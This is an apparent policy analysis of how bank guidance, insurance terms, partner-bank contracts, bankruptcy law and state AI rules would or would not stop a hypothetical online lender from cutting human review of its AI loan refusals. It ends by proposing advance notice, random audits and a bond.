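American bank regulators have long expected banks to test the models they use and have independent experts challenge them, and in April 2026 they replaced their main guidance on how to do so. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still calls for "effective challenge" by people with the expertise, independence and standing to change a model. But it is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, excludes generative AI and AI agents, and sets no enforceable standards. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the regulators also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models.

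The guidance concerns whether a model works, not whether a person checks each refusal, so a bank could test its model thoroughly and still have no reviewers. A bank may also use a model before testing is complete if it has an "urgent business need" and takes extra precautions. A bank trying to cut costs quickly could be tempted to interpret "urgent business need" broadly.

The scenario would still change if the lender were a bank, because examiners watch a weak bank closely and American law requires them to take stronger action as its capital falls. They can also act against unsafe practices caused by poor control of models. They would probably be inside the bank before June, but mainly to look for losses that threatened its survival. They might therefore miss wrongful refusals of good borrowers, which lose a bank some business without making its existing loans riskier. Most online lenders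 aren't banks, so bank examiners would not visit them in their own right.

### Insurers and business partners

An insurer could require human review as a condition of cover, but only if it covers AI at all. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professional firms. Verisk's exclusions would hardly affect the lender, since the lender's scoring model isn't generative and general liability policies rarely cover refused loans. An exclusion like Berkley's could leave the lender uninsured against claims from rejected applicants. Its insurer would then have no financial reason to ask how many reviewers the lender had.

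Business insurance policies are seldom public, so it is hard to know how many insurers ask for human review. A cyber insurance case shows how such a condition can fail. In 2022 Travelers sued to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The manufacturer had stated that it required a second proof of identity at login, but Travelers found that this protected only its firewall. They agreed to void the policy. A lender that told its insurer it had about 40 reviewers and then kept only eight could similarly lose its cover after the harm was done, leaving nobody to pay the applicants for that harm.

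A partner bank might notice the cut sooner. Many American online lenders find borrowers for a bank that formally makes the loans. The bank's contract may let it inspect the lender's records and approve changes to how the lender assesses applicants. If it received monthly reports, it could learn of the cut within weeks. But it would care more about borrowers who default than about good applicants whom the AI turned away. It might also hesitate to end the contract, since that could bankrupt the lender immediately.

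The layoffs might not alert anyone else. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that since October 1 Connecticut has required employers to disclose in formal layoff notices whether AI was involved. But federal law generally requires such a notice only when at least 50 people at one site lose their jobs, and the lender is dismissing 32.

### Unpaid premiums and bankruptcy

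If the lender stops paying premiums, its insurance can end quickly. Standard American business policies let the insurer cancel on ten days' notice for nonpayment, though some states require longer. Most professional liability policies also cover only claims made while the policy is in force. If the lender wrongly refused someone a loan in February, its policy lapsed in May, and the applicant sued in August, the policy would pay nothing unless the lender had bought extra coverage for late claims, which a lender short of cash is unlikely to have done.

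Bankruptcy does not cancel the lender's legal duties. A firm that reorganizes under Chapter 11 of the US bankruptcy code must still obey state law, and a court can dismiss its case or order its liquidation if it fails to keep appropriate insurance. Bankruptcy puts most private lawsuits on hold, but regulators can still seek an order requiring the firm to comply. They can generally collect a fine only through the bankruptcy process, where it competes with other debts. Colorado's attorney general could therefore still demand human review for applicants who asked for it, but the threat of a $20,000 penalty would lose most of its deterrent effect.

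Contractual promises are weaker, because a bankrupt firm can usually ask the court to let it reject a contract it no longer wants to perform. If the lender rejected a contract that required human review, the partner bank would get a claim for damages and probably recover only part of it. Refused applicants were never parties to the contract, so they would get nothing from it.

### The lender under each rule

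| Rule | Binds this lender in early 2027? | Would it prevent the cut? | Who might notice, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No, not until December 2027 | Possibly, if eight reviewers lack the necessary support | Financial supervisor, after the cash is gone |
| Colorado law | Yes | No, if eight can handle the requests | Applicants within weeks; attorney general months later |
| California automated-decision rules | Mostly not, because of the exemption for financial data | No, but unchecked decisions would bring new duties | State regulators, after a complaint |
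| California SB 1120 | No, only health insurers | No, it sets no caseload limit | Insurance regulators, after complaints or file checks |
| US bank guidance | No, and it isn't enforceable even for banks | No | Bank examiners, if the lender were a bank |
| Insurance policy | Only if it covers AI and requires review | Possibly | Insurer, at renewal or after a claim |
| Partner bank's contract | If the lender has one | Depends on its terms | Partner bank, perhaps within a month |

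The row on the EU AI Act assumes that the lender operates in the EU. Even a lender subject to every rule in the table could probably carry out the January cut without asking a regulator for permission.

### Three additions that would close most of the gaps

The easiest requirement to add would be advance notice. A firm that uses AI for decisions such as lending would have to tell its regulator 30 days before cutting human review time per AI decision by more than a quarter, and report how many months of cash it had left. The firm's managers would already know both figures, so preparing the notice might take a day or two. The regulator would need enough staff to read the notices, and two days a week of staff time for a whole state would not be enough. A firm would struggle to hide a cut because the staff it had dismissed would know about it.

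Firms would object that news of their cash position could frighten creditors and cause the firms to fail. Regulators could keep the notices confidential, as they do with much of what banks tell them. Another objection is that less review may be justified because the AI has improved or the firm is concentrating its reviews on risky cases. The notice would not forbid such changes, but it would give the regulator a reason to check them.

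The check would be an *assigned audit*, in which an auditor chosen by the regulator examines 400 random refusals from before the cut and 400 from after it. At the earlier price of $20,000 for a sample of this size, the lender would pay $40,000, about 3 percent of what the cut would save in six months. The lender makes 6,000 refusals a week, so the auditor could draw the second sample within days. If the share of wrong refusals had risen from 3 to 6 percent, the samples would be just large enough to distinguish the rise from chance.

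If the audit found a clear increase in errors, the lender would have to restore enough human review to reverse it or stop letting AI refuse applicants. Colorado would also need to specify that a shortage of cash doesn't make human review commercially unreasonable. The best objection to such an audit is that experienced lenders often disagree about whether someone is a good risk, so the auditor should count only clear mistakes, such as a misread income or another person's debt. This would miss some bad judgments. A lender that had to stop using AI might also make fewer loans, which would hurt the applicants the rule was meant to protect.

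Neither a notice nor an audit provides money to pay anyone when the lender fails. The lender could be required to hold a *bond* equal to three months of its original reviewers' wages, which is $800,000. If the lender collapsed, the bond would pay for people to recheck recent refusals and would compensate some of the applicants the lender had wronged. Assuming an annual price of 3 percent of the bond's value, a healthy firm would pay $24,000 a year. The company that issued the bond would have to warn the regulator 30 days before canceling it, as insurers of American trucking companies already do with liability cover. If the lender stopped paying the premium, the regulator would then find out before the protection ended.

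A firm in distress might find no one willing to sell it a bond, so it would have to buy one when it first began using AI for these decisions. This would be harder for new lenders than for established ones and might keep some useful competitors out of the market. Tying the bond to the number of automated refusals would reduce the burden on small lenders, but it would leave less money for each applicant if a lender's refusals grew faster than the regulator adjusted the bond.
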